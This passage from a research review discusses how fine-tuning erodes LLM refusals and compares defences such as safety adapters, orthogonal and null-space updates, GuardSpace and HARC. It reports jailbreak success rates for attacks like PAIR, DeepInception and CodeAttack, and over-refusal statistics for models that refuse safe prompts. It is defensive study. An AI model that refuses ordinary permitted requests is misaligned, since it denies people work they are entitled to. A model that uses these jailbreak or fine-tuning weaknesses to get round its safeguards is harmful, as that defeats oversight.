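Some of the other evidence for this account is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied activations between the original and fine-tuned models and found that the last layer affected refusal most. But replacing the activations after the last layer replaces nearly everything that determines the next token, so the method partly guarantees this result. They also halved attack success by giving the model a fixed, refusal-style opening. A model may continue such an opening whether or not it recognises harm, and a test on harmless requests would be needed to distinguish the two cases.

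Their main measurement has a similar problem. It uses the gradient $g_i$, which shows how the probability of a refusal $r_i$ to request $q_i$ responds to small changes in the weights:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r_i \mid q_i)$$

The largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, $\hat{F}$, measures sensitivity to the most influential change in the weights. After fine-tuning, it grew 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that this part of the route had become fragile. However, the gradients used to compute $\hat{F}$ tend to shrink when a refusal is nearly certain and grow when it becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore show higher sensitivity regardless of why it stopped.

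If fine-tuning does leave recognition intact, a safety component outside the fine-tuned weights could still use it.

### Adapters beside a frozen model

In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Apple built safety adapters that run beside the base model. These adapters only read the base model's activations, whereas LoRA changes the activations of the model it adapts. The base weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and all safety training goes into separate parameters $\phi$.

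The simplest use is as a classifier that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. The best design was a ladder adapter, a narrow copy of the base model that receives input from every layer of the original. The table compares it with a probe and two separate guard models, one small and one as large as the base model. Each cell gives the AUC with Qwen2.5 7B as the base, then with Mistral 7B.

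| Detector | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard model | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.62 |
| Ladder adapter | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Full-size guard model | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

The ladder adapter did about as well as the full-size guard model but added less than 1% to the computation, whereas the guard model doubles it. The adapter's advantage was largest for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). For unsafe requests, the much simpler probe came within 0.04 of the adapter.

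An adapter can also correct the base model's output. Krishna and colleagues mix the scores $z_b$ that the base model gives each vocabulary entry with scores $z_a$ from the adapter:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(\lambda z_b + (1-\lambda) z_a\big)$$

The output depends only on the base model's scores at $\lambda = 1$ and only on the adapter's scores at $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Sorry" and "First", and the base model scores them 1 and 3 while the adapter scores them 4 and 0. The probability of "Sorry" is then 12% at $\lambda = 1$, 73% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 98% at $\lambda = 0$. An operator can therefore adjust the strength of the correction by changing $\lambda$, without retraining.

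In the third use, a classifier sets $\lambda$. It leaves the base model unchanged on requests it classifies as safe and applies the second adapter to the rest. This design resembles SafeSwitch's but has a larger gate and uses a different kind of output correction.

Krishna and colleagues tested the corrections on Zephyr 7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, which makes the adapters' effect easier to see. They trained each version with DPO on the same preference data. One adapter was an improved ladder, and the other was a trainable copy of the model's last two layers. The table again reports MT-Bench for conversation and MMLU for knowledge. StrongREJECT scores how useful the answers to harmful requests are, so lower is safer, and JailbreakBench gives the percentage of safe responses.

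| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Copied layers with gate | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Ladder adapter with gate | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |

With the gate, both adapters kept more of the model's ordinary performance than LoRA did. The copied layers with the gate added less than 8% to the computation, and the ladder version less than 2%.

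Without the gate, the advantage mostly disappeared. The copied layers kept 92% of the original MT-Bench score, compared with 90% for LoRA, but reduced the StrongREJECT score slightly less. The ladder adapter kept 91% at its best setting but reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45%. Separate parameters alone therefore did little to lower the alignment tax. A fairer test would use the same gate to choose between the original model and the LoRA version. It would need more computation but would show whether the adapters contribute anything beyond efficiency.

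Some of the ladder adapter's apparent safety may also come from poor answers. Its conversational quality fell quickly once $\lambda$ dropped below 0.4, and the gated version used $\lambda = 0$ on requests it flagged. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so garbled text can count as safe. None of the four benchmarks measures over-refusal, so how often the gate brings in the adapter by mistake is unknown from these results.

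A developer can retrain one of these adapters without changing the base model, but fine-tuning the base model changes the activations that the adapter learned to read. A separable component may still work after such changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple safety component extracted from an aligned model restored safety without additional training when it was reattached after harmful fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals. Unlike the adapters, that component was not designed to read internal activations.

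### Adding safety in an orthogonal subspace

Another approach keeps one set of weights but tries to confine the safety update to directions that the rest of the model does not use. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA does this by default.

Their explanation uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction that the matrix responds to and an output direction in which it writes the result, with a number for the strength of the connection. Let $V_0$ contain the strongest input directions of the original matrix $W_0$, and $V_\Delta$ those of the safety update $\Delta W$. Mou and colleagues' condition for non-interference is

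$$V_\Delta^\top V_0 \approx 0$$

which means that the update responds to different parts of the input from the original matrix. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the original matrix reads only the first. One safety update reads only the second number, so it meets the condition, and another reads both:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

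| Activation | Original output | Added by $\Delta W_1$ | Added by $\Delta W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 15) |
| Harmful, (5, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 18) |

The first update changes the output only for the harmful request, but this also depends on the harmless activation having a zero in second place. If that activation were $(5, 2)$, the orthogonal update would add $(0, 6)$ to the output for the harmless request, so orthogonality to the old weights is not enough to protect ordinary tasks. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a more direct condition, $\Delta W K = 0$, where $K$ contains the activations from general tasks. An update that satisfies this condition cannot change the layer's output on those activations.

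Mou and colleagues trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with full fine-tuning plus 12,000 general examples. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model and training | Attack success | MT-Bench | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
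| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, with general data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full, with general data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

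LoRA gave a much better balance in both models. In Mistral 7B, it lowered attack success from 56.7% to 7.2%, with somewhat larger losses on MT-Bench and MMLU. The result did not hold with DPO, where LoRA preserved ordinary performance but left attack success at 29.4% in Qwen and 11.2% in Llama.

Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the fall in Llama's MMLU score to 9.3%, because guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. LoRA may therefore have helped mainly by limiting over-refusal. We can't tell from its scores on ordinary benchmarks whether it also limits refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

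LoRA also worked for a series of safety updates. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while the model's MMLU score barely changed. But they compared this with full fine-tuning by DPO, so the two methods differed in training objective as well as type of update. They also used a fixed set of attacks and left adaptive attackers to later work.

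The evidence for orthogonality is less convincing than the evidence for LoRA. Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. In a model of Llama's size, the largest similarity between random directions would be roughly 0.06 across all the matrices, so a low similarity is close to what chance would produce. Eight directions are also a tiny part of a 4,096-dimensional space. A typical weight matrix responds to nearly every direction to some extent, so no update can be orthogonal to all of it.

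Two other measurements give the idea better support. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so a smaller update does not explain the smaller losses. LoRA also shifted activations less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreak prompts, as a selective safety update should. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on finance and code, ordinary performance fell more than it did with safety training.

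### The case against a safety subspace

If safety occupied its own subspace, a developer could protect it during later fine-tuning by removing any part of the update that entered it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters:

1. Subtract the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, to obtain an alignment update.
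2. Use singular value decomposition to find the update's $k$ strongest output directions, $U_k$.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on a new task, giving a task update $\Delta_T$.
4. Split $\Delta_T$ into the part inside the candidate safety subspace and the part outside it.
5. Add one part back to the aligned model and test the result.

The split uses the projection

$$\Delta_T^{\text{inside}} = U_k U_k^\top \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T^{\text{outside}} = \Delta_T - U_k U_k^\top \Delta_T$$

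They repeated the procedure with models that they had trained specifically on safe responses, and with random subspaces as a control.

Maths updates and harmful updates had the same share of their squared length inside the candidate subspace, and this share was no larger than in a random subspace. However, keeping the part of an update inside the candidate subspace improved maths more than keeping an equally large random part, and it also made harmful training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a strong effect, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

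They then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the resulting weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. In a related test, they kept only the strongest quarter of the directions. This preserved about 46% of the maths gain and 16% of the added harmfulness in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but about 14% of the maths gain and 39% of the added harmfulness in Qwen2.5 7B. These percentages come from small differences in rounded scores, but they show no consistent way to keep the maths gain while removing the harmfulness.

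Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates, in case safety had a subspace that their first method missed. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the main output directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. All the updates overlapped more than random ones would. For the models trained specifically on safety, the largest overlap was between the safety update and the maths update. This is the strongest result against separate safety learning, because a maths update should have little reason to change directions that only safety uses.

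But both of their safety updates also included more general learning. The alignment update covers everything a base model learns while becoming a chat model, including how to follow instructions. The other update also started from a base model, so the model had to learn to respond to questions as well as to respond safely. Some overlap with general learning was therefore likely. A comparison with a model already trained on ordinary instructions would isolate safety better.

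Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment compared activations for maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. They take this as evidence that safety isn't linearly separable in activations either, but the measurement doesn't establish that. Suppose harmful prompts cluster around $(3, 1)$ and harmless ones around $(1, 3)$, with some spread in every direction. Both groups span the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but a straight line can still separate them. The result is therefore compatible with the successful harm probes in other studies.

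### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The findings of Mou and colleagues and of Ponkshe and colleagues could both be right, because the two groups measured different things. Mou and colleagues compared the input directions of a new safety update with the strongest directions of the original weights, to see whether the update avoids them. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the output directions of a safety update with those of other updates, to see whether they share any.

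Suppose a layer has three input numbers. The original weights use only the first, and safety training changes only how the layer uses the second, so the original abilities stay intact. If later maths training also changed only how the layer uses the second number, it could damage refusal. The maths and safety updates would both be orthogonal to the original weights, but not to each other.

A developer can therefore add safety with little damage to existing abilities and still lose it during later fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues' main experiments support the first claim, but they do not test the second by fine-tuning the patched model on an ordinary task.

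Keeping the updates orthogonal at the start may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this separation is unstable, because the curvature of the task's loss gradually steers training into directions that matter for safety. Under its assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would cause 16 times the damage. A defence that checks only the update's initial direction would miss this later drift.

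### Attention heads with two roles

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the overlap between safety and task learning in attention heads. They noticed that methods for making a model more truthful also made it easier to jailbreak. To study this, they trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter to make Llama 3 8B hallucinate, then steered the model in the opposite direction.

| Steering toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success |
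|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Next, they switched off one head at a time and counted it as a hallucination head if this hurt the false answer more than the true one. They used the same test on refusals and harmful answers to find safety attention heads. The two groups overlapped notably. Disabling the 20 strongest shared heads greatly increased attack success, so those heads contribute to refusal.

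This suggests how harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusal. Training that suppresses hallucination in a shared head may also suppress refusal. Son and colleagues' finding that safety refusals overlap with "I don't know" answers makes some connection plausible. But the steering comparison doesn't include a random direction of the same strength, and strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways. The trade-off is small at strength 2 and severe only at strength 3.

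To protect refusal, Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate refusal features from hallucination features in the shared heads. At each step of fine-tuning, they removed the part of the gradient that lay in the refusal subspace $S$:

$$g' = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

where $\Pi_S$ is the projection onto $S$. AdvBench attack success after commonsense training was 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for plain LoRA, and average accuracy was 75.1% compared with 76.4%. The claimed accuracy gain of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning appears to be an error. The paper gives that baseline an average of 56.2%, but its individual scores average about 68.7%, so the gain is closer to six points.

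### Freezing the units that matter for safety

The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is more favorable to separation. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, it holds that current safety training teaches a model to make an implicit choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. The model makes this choice at the beginning of its answer, and a small number of units may be enough to support it.

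Li and Kim divide a model's units into four types: safety-critical, utility-critical, complex and redundant. They report that freezing certain safety-critical units during fine-tuning lets a model learn a new task while staying safe. They also use redundant units as an "alignment budget", so that safety training does not have to repurpose units that other abilities depend on.

An earlier test of freezing was much less successful. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports that freezing safety-critical neurons preserved safety only when fine-tuning used just 10 examples and more than half of those neurons stayed frozen. Its explanation is that fine-tuning can create new routes around the frozen neurons. The two studies selected their units differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But freezing the units that refusal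 needs doesn't guarantee that refusal will survive, because the rest of the model can still change their inputs and how their outputs are used.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), discussing similar hypotheses, argues that localised components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to a finished model. A binary choice also fits plain refusals better than partial answers. Li himself treats early commitment as a weakness, and calls for models that reconsider throughout an answer whether to continue.

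Other methods do not require safety to occupy separate weights. They let all the weights change but limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) constrains fine-tuning most strongly at the first tokens of an answer, where current safety training has most of its effect. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead identifies safety-related tokens and keeps the fine-tuned model's confidence in them close to the original model's.

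### Updates that harmful prompts cannot activate

Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, protects the model's response to harmful prompts without having to find every safety-critical unit. For each layer, they collect the activations $X$ from a few hundred harmful prompts and find the input directions that these activations do not use. A projection $P$ then restricts the fine-tuning update to those directions. For the collected activations, $PX = 0$, so

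$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

whatever the adapter $BA$ learns. $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. If harmful activations used only the first of two numbers, the update could read only the second. This reverses the condition $\Delta W K = 0$, which protects general tasks during safety training.

The formula guarantees unchanged behaviour only on the activations used to build the projection, so protection on new requests depends on how similar their activations are to those. When the projection was built from 120 harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses after training on a mixture of maths and harmful data was 24.8%. With more than 220 prompts, the rate fell to between 4% and 6%.

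GuardSpace also starts its adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but most of the protection comes from the projection. With 10% harmful examples in the training data, removing the projection raised harmful responses from 3.6% to 52%, while removing this starting point raised them only to 5.2%.

The results for entirely harmless training data are more relevant to accidental damage. Llama 2 7B gave these results after training on maths problems:

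| Method | Harmful responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| LoRA with safety examples | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| AsFT, an earlier constraint on harmful directions | 2.4% | 23.2% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 26.0% |

GuardSpace prevented most of the safety loss without lowering maths accuracy. AsFT was slightly safer in this test, so GuardSpace's main advantage was accuracy. GuardSpace had a safety advantage only when the training data included harmful examples.

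These results seem to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that removing candidate safety directions also removed useful learning. But they removed the directions from the weight update after training had finished, whereas GuardSpace applies its constraint throughout training, so the model can learn the task in the remaining directions. GuardSpace also derives its directions from activations on harmful prompts rather than from the weight changes that turned a base model into a chat model. Safety and task learning may therefore overlap by default but be separable when training is constrained to keep them apart.

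## Training refusal to follow from harm recognition

Adapters, gates and constrained updates all separate refusal from something else the model does. Chua and colleagues propose the opposite in their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They argue that if jailbreaks work because a model can recognise harm without refusing, training should make recognition and refusal rise together.

The two proposals start from similar evidence, partly from the same model. Han and colleagues projected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B onto two dimensions and drew one boundary between safe and unsafe requests and another between refused and answered ones. The boundaries were nearly perpendicular in the deeper layers, so Han and colleagues gave SafeSwitch two separate probes. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions diverged most in the same model's later layers, and trained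 those layers to bring the directions together.

### How HARC works

HARC uses one harm direction and one refusal direction in the prompt, and another pair in the answer. The prompt directions come from 300 harmful and 300 ordinary requests, read at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues used. For the answer, Chua and colleagues reuse the harm direction from their jailbreak measurements and subtract harmful answers from refusals to get a refusal direction. They obtain the harmful answers by erasing the model's refusal direction, because the model normally refuses harmful requests.

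During training, they measure how strongly each prompt activates the two prompt directions:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{request}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{template}}, v_{\text{ref}})$$

A hinge loss, which penalises a value only until it reaches a threshold, then applies to both. On a harmful prompt, both values should be at least $m = 0.5$. On a harmless prompt, neither should be above zero:

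$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Some made-up values show what the loss corrects:

| Prompt | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, recognised and refused | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Harmful, recognised but answered | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
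| Harmful, not recognised | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Harmless, refused because of its wording | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

In the second row, training raises the refusal signal without changing the harm signal. The question about killing the lights could be an example of the last row, where training lowers the refusal signal. The same loss applies to the answer directions, because some attacks leave little harm signal in the prompt.

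Two more terms complete the training. One is ordinary supervised training on refusals. The other compares the tuned model with the original on harmless conversations, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. This term discourages changes to ordinary answers, and Chua and colleagues give it ten times the weight of the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal text}}$$

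The hinge losses apply only at a few layers. To choose them, Chua and colleagues score each layer by

$$\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v'_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|$$

where a prime marks an answer direction. The score is high when harm and refusal are far apart but each keeps a similar direction from prompt to answer. Training starts on the two best layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps. It settled on layers 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

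Training also changes the activations, so the original directions gradually go out of date. Every 200 steps, Chua and colleagues compute new directions and combine them with the old ones, weighting the new at 30% and the old at 70%. All the changes go into a LoRA adapter with about 1% as many weights as the model. The adapter has no gate, so it stays on for every request.

### Whether the loss couples the two signals

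The hinge loss does not make refusal depend on harm recognition. It is a sum of two separate penalties, and a model could keep both low by learning two unrelated ways to spot harmful prompts. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the method enforces coupling only indirectly.

The cosine between the harm and refusal directions rises considerably in the trained layers and stays high in later layers. Persona and rewriting jailbreaks, which used to suppress one signal or the other, also come to resemble plain harmful requests. Coupling the two signals should produce this change in the jailbreaks, but stronger training on each signal separately might also produce it.

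Steering would test more directly whether HARC strengthens the link between harm recognition and refusal. If it does, adding the harm direction to harmless requests should cause more refusals after training than before. Another useful control would be to remove the harm half of the loss and train only the refusal signal. If this worked equally well, coupling would not explain the results.

### Three earlier methods

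Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary supervised training, DPO and three methods that act on the model's activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to what they were:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

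The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. After training, a harmful answer breaks down partway through, sometimes into incoherent text. In Llama 3 8B, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests, most of them made under attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Zou and colleagues suggested redirecting harmful activations toward refusal but left this to later work, and HARC comes close to doing it.

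RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, pushes harmful activations as far as possible from their original values. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha\lVert v_u \rVert - \beta\,\text{sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations on safe and unsafe text. The third term makes the activations for unsafe requests, $A_u$, more alike, so that the model refuses consistently. HARC's hinge loss stops at a threshold, but the second term here rewards larger changes without limit. This may be one reason that RepBend is sensitive to the weights of its terms, a limitation that Yousefpour and colleagues report.

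Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the closest of the three to a separate refusal component. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, leave the model's weights alone and use two vectors. A condition vector $c$ recognises the kind of prompt to refuse, and a behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model to refuse it:

$$h' = h + f(h, c)\,\alpha v$$

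The gate $f$ equals 1 when the activation meets the condition and 0 otherwise. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 2.4%. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful ones than XSTest's prompts are.

### The main results

The tests used four attacks on requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful behaviours: PAIR, persuasive rewrites, DeepInception and CodeAttack. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fully complies). What Chua and colleagues call the attack success rate is the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

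$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean} - 1}{4}$$

The table lists this result as a harmfulness score because it differs from the share of attacks that succeed. The score is 0.1 if 10 responses in 100 comply fully and the rest decline, but it is also 0.1 if 40 give only a warning or general information and the rest decline. Each cell gives the score for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Harmfulness score | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless CoCoNot requests refused | General ability |
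|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 / 0.632 | 10.9% / 9.1% | 7.4% / 9.4% | 0.668 / 0.714 |
| Supervised training | 0.157 / 0.257 | 23.9% / 33.9% | 27.5% / 40.9% | 0.647 / 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 / 0.324 | 48.8% / 16.5% | 22.1% / 15.4% | 0.645 / 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 11.3% / 5.7% | 5.4% / 8.1% | 0.666 / 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 / 0.019 | 87.8% / 100% | 80.5% / 100% | 0.551 / 0.462 |
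| CAST | 0.355 / 0.589 | 28.3% / 12.6% | 26.2% / 13.4% | 0.559 / 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 3.5% / 2.6% | 8.1% / 4.2% | 0.670 / 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 / 0.260 | 10.0% / 5.7% | 19.5% / 9.4% | 0.660 / 0.711 |

HARC greatly reduced harmful answers in both Llama and Qwen and, unusually for safety training, also reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts. In Llama, DPO and RepBend had lower harmfulness scores than HARC, but the models trained with them refused about half and nearly nine tenths of the safe prompts, respectively. With HARC, refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests rose slightly in Llama and fell by more than half in Qwen.

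As Chua and colleagues report, HARC is the only method that makes none of the three categories worse on average. In Llama, however, Circuit Breakers misses that standard by only 0.002 in general ability, which is probably noise. HARC's advantage is much clearer in Qwen, where Circuit Breakers reduced the harmfulness score only to 0.509, even after Chua and colleagues adjusted its settings.

The RepBend results are hard to take at face value. Yousefpour and colleagues report that their Llama 3 8B model answered 84.1% of safe XSTest prompts, close to the original model's 85.1%. Chua and colleagues reimplemented the method from the paper's description, and their Llama 3.1 model refused 87.8% of the safe prompts. The models and judges differ, but not enough to make so many refusals likely if the method was working as intended. Chua and colleagues' Qwen model also satisfied only 0.4% of the prompts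 in an instruction-following test.

A bigger problem with the CAST results is that Chua and colleagues mention no condition vector, though they describe how they extracted the refusal vector and where they added it. Without a condition vector, CAST pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt. That would explain why Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 58%, since a working gate should not apply the refusal vector to such problems. CAST is the only gated method in the comparison, so these results are weak evidence against separate refusal components. The comparison also omits *AlphaSteer* (2025), a newer method that Chua and colleagues cite, which adds a null-space constraint to refusal steering.

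### What each part of the training contributes

Supervised training used the same data as HARC, so adding HARC's other losses one at a time shows what each contributes. The average in the next table covers PAIR, persuasive rewrites and CodeAttack. Each cell again lists the Llama result first, then Qwen.

| Losses | Average harmfulness score | CodeAttack only | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
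| Refusal text | 0.180 / 0.312 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 23.9% / 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 / 0.400 | 0.390 / 0.490 | 6.5% / 9.6% |
| Both, with prompt coupling | 0.120 / 0.147 | 0.270 / 0.270 | 3.9% / 5.7% |
| Both, with answer coupling | 0.113 / 0.217 | 0.220 / 0.330 | 7.8% / 10.4% |
| All four | 0.120 / 0.173 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 3.5% / 2.6% |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the KL term, which does not involve the harm or refusal directions. It also made the models somewhat easier to jailbreak, although Chua and colleagues describe robustness as essentially unchanged.

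The coupling losses then cut the harmfulness score by about half in Llama and by more than half in Qwen, and reduced over-refusal further. This is the best evidence for HARC, because both kinds of error fell with the same training data, so the models had become better at choosing which requests to refuse.

The evidence for coupling at both the prompt and the answer is weaker. In Llama, training on the prompt alone gave the same harmfulness score as the full method and refused about one more safe prompt out of 250. In Qwen, the full method caused less over-refusal but let through slightly more harmful answers. The full method also did worse against CodeAttack than either half alone, even though answer coupling should help most there because CodeAttack leaves almost no harm signal in the prompt. With 100 requests per attack, some of these differences may be due to chance.

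### Code obfuscation, DPO and larger models

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC, with scores of 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can strengthen existing harm recognition but cannot create it, so it has little to strengthen when the model internally represents a disguised request as harmless.

They add that the loss produces almost no gradient on such prompts, because their activations are nearly perpendicular to the harm and refusal directions. This second point is mistaken. A small push toward a direction changes the cosine in proportion to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the direction. $\sin\theta$ is highest at a right angle, where it is 1, and falls to 0.6 at a cosine of 0.8. The loss would therefore produce a large gradient on these prompts if they were in the training data.

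The training set contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, so any improvement had to come from training on other harmful requests. Chua and colleagues suggest including obfuscated requests when computing the directions, and adding them to the training data would be another obvious step. The attack can still be stopped when recognition is weak. Xie and colleagues' DeepRefusal stopped it in Llama 3 8B but barely helped Mistral 7B.

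Adding DPO after HARC had opposite effects on the overall harmfulness scores of Llama and Qwen. In Llama, it lowered the score from 0.092 to 0.015 but more than doubled refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests. In Qwen, it nearly doubled the score. CodeAttack became less effective, but the score rose from 0.140 to 0.350 for PAIR and from 0.040 to 0.270 for persuasive rewrites. The DPO stage did not include the coupling losses, so it may have undone part of HARC's training. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that HARC's effect will survive later training.

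Chua and colleagues also tested HARC on two larger models, without the competing methods.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B: before → after | Qwen 2.5 72B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmfulness score | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
| CodeAttack only | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| Harmless CoCoNot requests refused | 2.0% → 7.4% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

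The protection held up well in the larger models, but over-refusal no longer fell. Both models refused more harmless requests after training, and Qwen refused more than five times as many from CoCoNot. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal as close to the original level, which is reasonable for Llama on XSTest but not for Qwen on CoCoNot. Before training, these models rarely refused such requests, so HARC had few errors to correct and more room to introduce new ones.

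### How much recognition there is to use

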